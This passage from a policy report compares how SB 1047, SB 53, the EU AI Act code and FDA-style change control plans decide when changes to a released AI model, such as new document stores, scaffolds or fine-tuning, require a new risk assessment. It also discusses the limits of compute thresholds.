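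### A model combined with other software

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to covering components. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to assess their risks and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from the models and their derivatives. A derivative could be an unmodified copy, a copy with limited fine-tuning, or a copy combined with other software. All three invented changes would have produced a derivative, whoever made them.

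This meant that the developer's duty of care extended beyond the weights it had released, though not every change required a new test. The definition was very broad, since almost every useful AI product combines a model with other software. A developer cannot inspect products built by strangers, but it can test the kinds of product they are likely to build, so the broad definition would have been easier to defend as a rule for the first assessment than for each derivative.

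Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on a compute threshold but omits the wider duty of care for derivatives.

### Changes approved in advance

Medical device regulation offers another way to handle changes that a company expects to make. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can include a predetermined change control plan when it submits the device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out a listed change without a new submission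 if it follows the agreed method and the change passes its tests. A change outside the plan needs a new submission if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

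A plan for the hypothetical document store might allow collections of scientific papers up to a stated size. The developer would agree to test the model before each launch by putting hazardous passages directly into its input, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and to carry out a full assessment if the score rose by more than an agreed amount. The developer would set both the test and the limit before it had a product waiting to launch, because a waiting product would add pressure to interpret a result generously.

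The comparison has limits. A medical device has a stated purpose, such as finding tumours in scans, so there are fewer changes to plan for than with a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything. The plan also covers only the maker's own changes. Neither the European code nor SB 53 requires a regulator to approve a model before release, so there is no approval to attach a plan to.

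### The three changes compared

The table shows whether each change to the invented model would require a new assessment. The FDA row shows what the result would be if the FDA's approach were applied to AI models.

| Rule | New document store | New scaffold | Fine-tune with 1% of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, developer makes the change | If material | If material | If material |
| EU Code, another company makes it | If material and the developer learns of it | If material and the developer learns of it | If material and the developer learns of it |
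| EU guidelines, duties of that other company | None as a model provider | None as a model provider | Normally none |
| SB 53, developer makes the change | Depends on the developer's framework | Depends on the developer's framework | Depends on the developer's framework |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No automatic new test, but a derivative | No automatic new test, but a derivative | No automatic new test, but a derivative |
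| FDA-style plan | Only the agreed tests, if listed | Only the agreed tests, if listed | Only the agreed tests, if listed |

None of these rules clearly requires a full new assessment for any of the three changes regardless of the change's effect. The EU Code comes closest because its test is whether the change matters, and it lists additional tools as an example.

### What compute thresholds miss

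Training compute is a practical measure for regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts, and it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number. The European Commission's guidelines call it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable one at present. Training compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers a law should cover, since that decision has to come before anyone can test the model.

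A compute threshold works much less well for deciding when to test again. Connecting a document store or replacing a scaffold uses no training compute, so neither change counts toward the threshold, however much it raises the score. Even useful fine-tuning can fall far below the threshold. The Commission sets its threshold at a third of the original model's training compute, which is more than 300 times the share that Toolformer needed.

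The counting rules leave out other sources of capability. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one, and the Commission's guidelines don't require providers to count the compute used to train the larger model. The smaller model can therefore gain abilities that took far more compute to create than its own total includes. The total also excludes the inference budget.

Compute thresholds can also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected its duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and suggested thresholds based partly on capability. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission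 planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. A higher threshold would exclude less advanced models but wouldn't detect a new component.

Regulators could keep using compute to decide which developers are covered, and use changes to components to trigger new tests. A covered developer would then screen each new or changed component before deciding whether to run a full assessment. The EU Code already contains most of this, but each signatory chooses its own trigger points and decides what is material.

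Such a rule would still depend on the developer knowing about the change. The Code suggests watching software repositories and public forums to see how people use a model. This could reveal a popular new scaffold, but not private files that someone connects to downloaded weights. The developer's pre-release assessment is the only one likely to cover that system, and only if its evaluators tried something similar.
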